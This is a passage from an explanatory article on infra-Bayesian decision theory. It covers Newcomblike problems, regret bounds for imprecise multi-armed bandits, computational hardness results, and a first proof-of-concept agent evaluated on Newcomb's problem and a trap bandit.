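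The mean loss falls more slowly when the predictor is more accurate. Murphy can make roughly 1/ε false predictions, so with ε = 0.01 he makes about 100, and the agent needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same mean loss. With a perfect predictor, ε is 0 and Murphy can repeat the false prediction forever. The mean loss then stays at 0.999 however long the agent plays, which is why the theorem requires pseudocausality.

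Repetition helps because it raises the value of a contradiction, which is worth one best outcome in a single round and 100 best outcomes in a game of 100 rounds. As before, an infinite Nirvana reward is enough in a single round for any positive ε.

### Learners that value actions separately

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, does badly in such problems. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse studied *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and favour the action with the highest estimate. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, these learners can converge only to *ratifiable* policies and may never converge to an optimal one.

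A policy is ratifiable if no other action looks better when the agent follows it and the predictor expects this. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing isn't, because taking both boxes looks $1,000 better whatever the predictor expects. The exploring agent described earlier learned to two-box for the same reason. An agent with a belief function can avoid this failure because it assigns values to whole policies, so the value it gives two-boxing reflects the fact that the predictor will have left one box empty.

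### How fast an agent can learn

Learnability requires regret to vanish in the limit, however slowly. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies how quickly regret vanishes in a simple setting called a *bandit*, where an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Each arm in Kosoy's version has an unknown credal set instead of the usual single unknown probability distribution, and an adversary picks a distribution from that set each time the agent plays the arm.

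Let V* be the best worst-case expected reward of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is

R_T = T · V* − (the agent's expected total reward)

Against the worst adversary, this regret is the same as the regret defined earlier, without discounting. It can be negative if the adversary does less harm than he could. This standard is easier to meet than the usual one for adversarial bandits, which compares the agent with the best fixed arm in hindsight.

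For a large class of these problems, Kosoy gives a learner whose total regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T. Its average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Ignoring constants, the average is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after 1,000,000.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends such bounds to a broader setting that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states. In one of its examples, a hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and allows any outcome to follow from the others. For the recommended action, it gives only a lower limit on the expected sum of the reward and a number attached to the next state.

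These results don't cover how much computation the learner needs. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) studies this question when the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. For example, a hypothesis may specify the average of one measured quantity for each arm and leave another quantity unspecified. The simpler of the paper's algorithms works as follows.

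1. The agent keeps a region of combinations of arm and average outcome that it considers possible. The region starts out very small.
2. If the region contains no outcome for some arm, the agent picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst-case reward within the region.
3. It plays this arm n times and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the region, it enlarges the region to include the average.

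The agent assumes the worst within the region but is optimistic about the region itself. It starts by supposing that the adversary has few options and adds others only when it sees him use them. The agent may never learn everything the adversary could do, but options he never uses do not harm it.

Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. A block of n plays that ends in an enlargement may increase the regret by up to about n. In any other block, the error in the average is about 1/√n per play, which adds up to √n per block and T/√n over the whole game. The best block length is n = T^(2/3), which gives a regret of about T^(2/3).

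A better algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes have strayed far enough from the region, and its regret is about √T apart from logarithmic factors. For a game of 1,000,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 10,000 and 1,000 if one ignores constants and logarithms. No algorithm can improve on √T by much, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already have that limit. (According to Kosoy and Pathak, the AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T, working from their notes.)

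The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists. One such change replaces the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard.

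None of these bandit problems includes a predictor, but some Newcombian problems fit the format if each arm stands for a complete policy for one round. Perfect full-box transparent Newcomb then has four arms, two of which pay $1,000,000. Kosoy and Pathak note that a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits has a regret of about √T when there are finitely many arms. It would therefore eventually play the $1,000,000 arms almost all the time, even though the problem isn't pseudocausal.

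This works because the learner's record includes the policy it chose in each round, along with what it saw and did, like the record of intentions in one of the earlier repairs. But the predictor has to predict the policy the learner draws, even if it draws at random. The number of arms also grows quickly. A round with ten possible observations and two actions for each has 1,024 policies.

### The first implementation

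In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues described what they call the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. An infradistribution is an infinite set, but its corner points are enough to find the worst case, so the agent stores only those, as a finite list of a-measures. In each round, it computes the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, picks the policy with the highest value, draws an action from it, and updates the list.

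As a check, they gave the agent a single a-measure, which leaves Murphy nothing to choose. In four two-armed bandits, it made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian agent.

**Newcomb's problem.** The transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor of accuracy a reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2a − 1) + (1 − a). The agent's expected reward is then

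11 − 10a + p(20a − 11)

This rises with p if a is above 0.55 and falls if a is below 0.55. The agent correctly switched from two-boxing to one-boxing at a = 0.55.

The agent had nothing to learn, however, because its model already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Each policy therefore had a single expected value, and the agent only had to pick the policy with the highest one. An updateless agent using the same formula would do the same, and an evidential agent would switch between two-boxing and one-boxing at the same accuracy. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the right reason and the evidential agent doesn't. This test can't distinguish the two agents, but XOR blackmail or counterfactual mugging could.

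The agent's model also takes the policy as an input, so Murphy never chooses a prediction. The test therefore doesn't involve Nirvana, contradictions or pseudocausality.

In another test, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process may change these probabilities in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. It keeps doing this even if the first arm has been paying more, because the process might lower the first arm's probability once the agent switches.

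Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best choice for someone who knows the true probabilities. By that measure, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret can reach 0.3 per round, and the regret of an agent that always plays the first arm can reach 0.5. By Kosoy and Appel's definition, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret is zero, because no policy guarantees more than 0.4. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have played the second arm.

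In the **trap bandit**, the agent does learn something. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A safe world has only these rewards. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a 1,000 loss. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm gives the reward more often, but lets Murphy choose whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents give the risky world a definite probability.

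| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The Bayesian agents in the table always play the arm they think best. Thompson sampling, which chooses arms partly at random according to the agent's beliefs, hardly helped the agent with the wrong prior, whose median regret was still 595.2.

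The figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of disaster at each pull of the trapped arm. Each such pull would then add 9.6 to regret on average. In the mostly risky setting, the median regret is equivalent to one such pull for the infra-Bayesian agent and about 63 for the agent with the wrong prior. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means that it played that arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It learns which arm gives more reward so that it can avoid that arm, and therefore never finds out that the arm is safe.

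On these figures, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm is which avoids the arm with the higher reward if it thinks a risky world is more than 4% likely. An uninformed Bayesian agent that started at 50% would therefore have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The gap in the table is large because the Bayesian agent tested there was almost certain of something false. The infra-Bayesian agent is protected against that kind of mistake but does worse in safe worlds, in line with the earlier worry about pessimism. To do better there, it would have needed a prior over safe and risky worlds.

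This test combines an ordinary prior with worst-case evaluation and uses the a-measure update, but it doesn't compare that update with conditioning each distribution separately. The true world is also always one the agent considers, whereas Kosoy developed the theory for agents that can't describe their world completely.

Aryal and colleagues also report that their regret bounds are still linear, so they don't guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks. They are working on problems with several steps, such as transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. A repeated game of noisy transparent Newcomb would be a good test of the convergence theorem. An agent that starts with several hypotheses about the predictor would have to learn to leave the $1,000 when it sees a full box. Its results could be compared with the losses calculated above for 10% noise, which are what an agent with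 the right model could expect.
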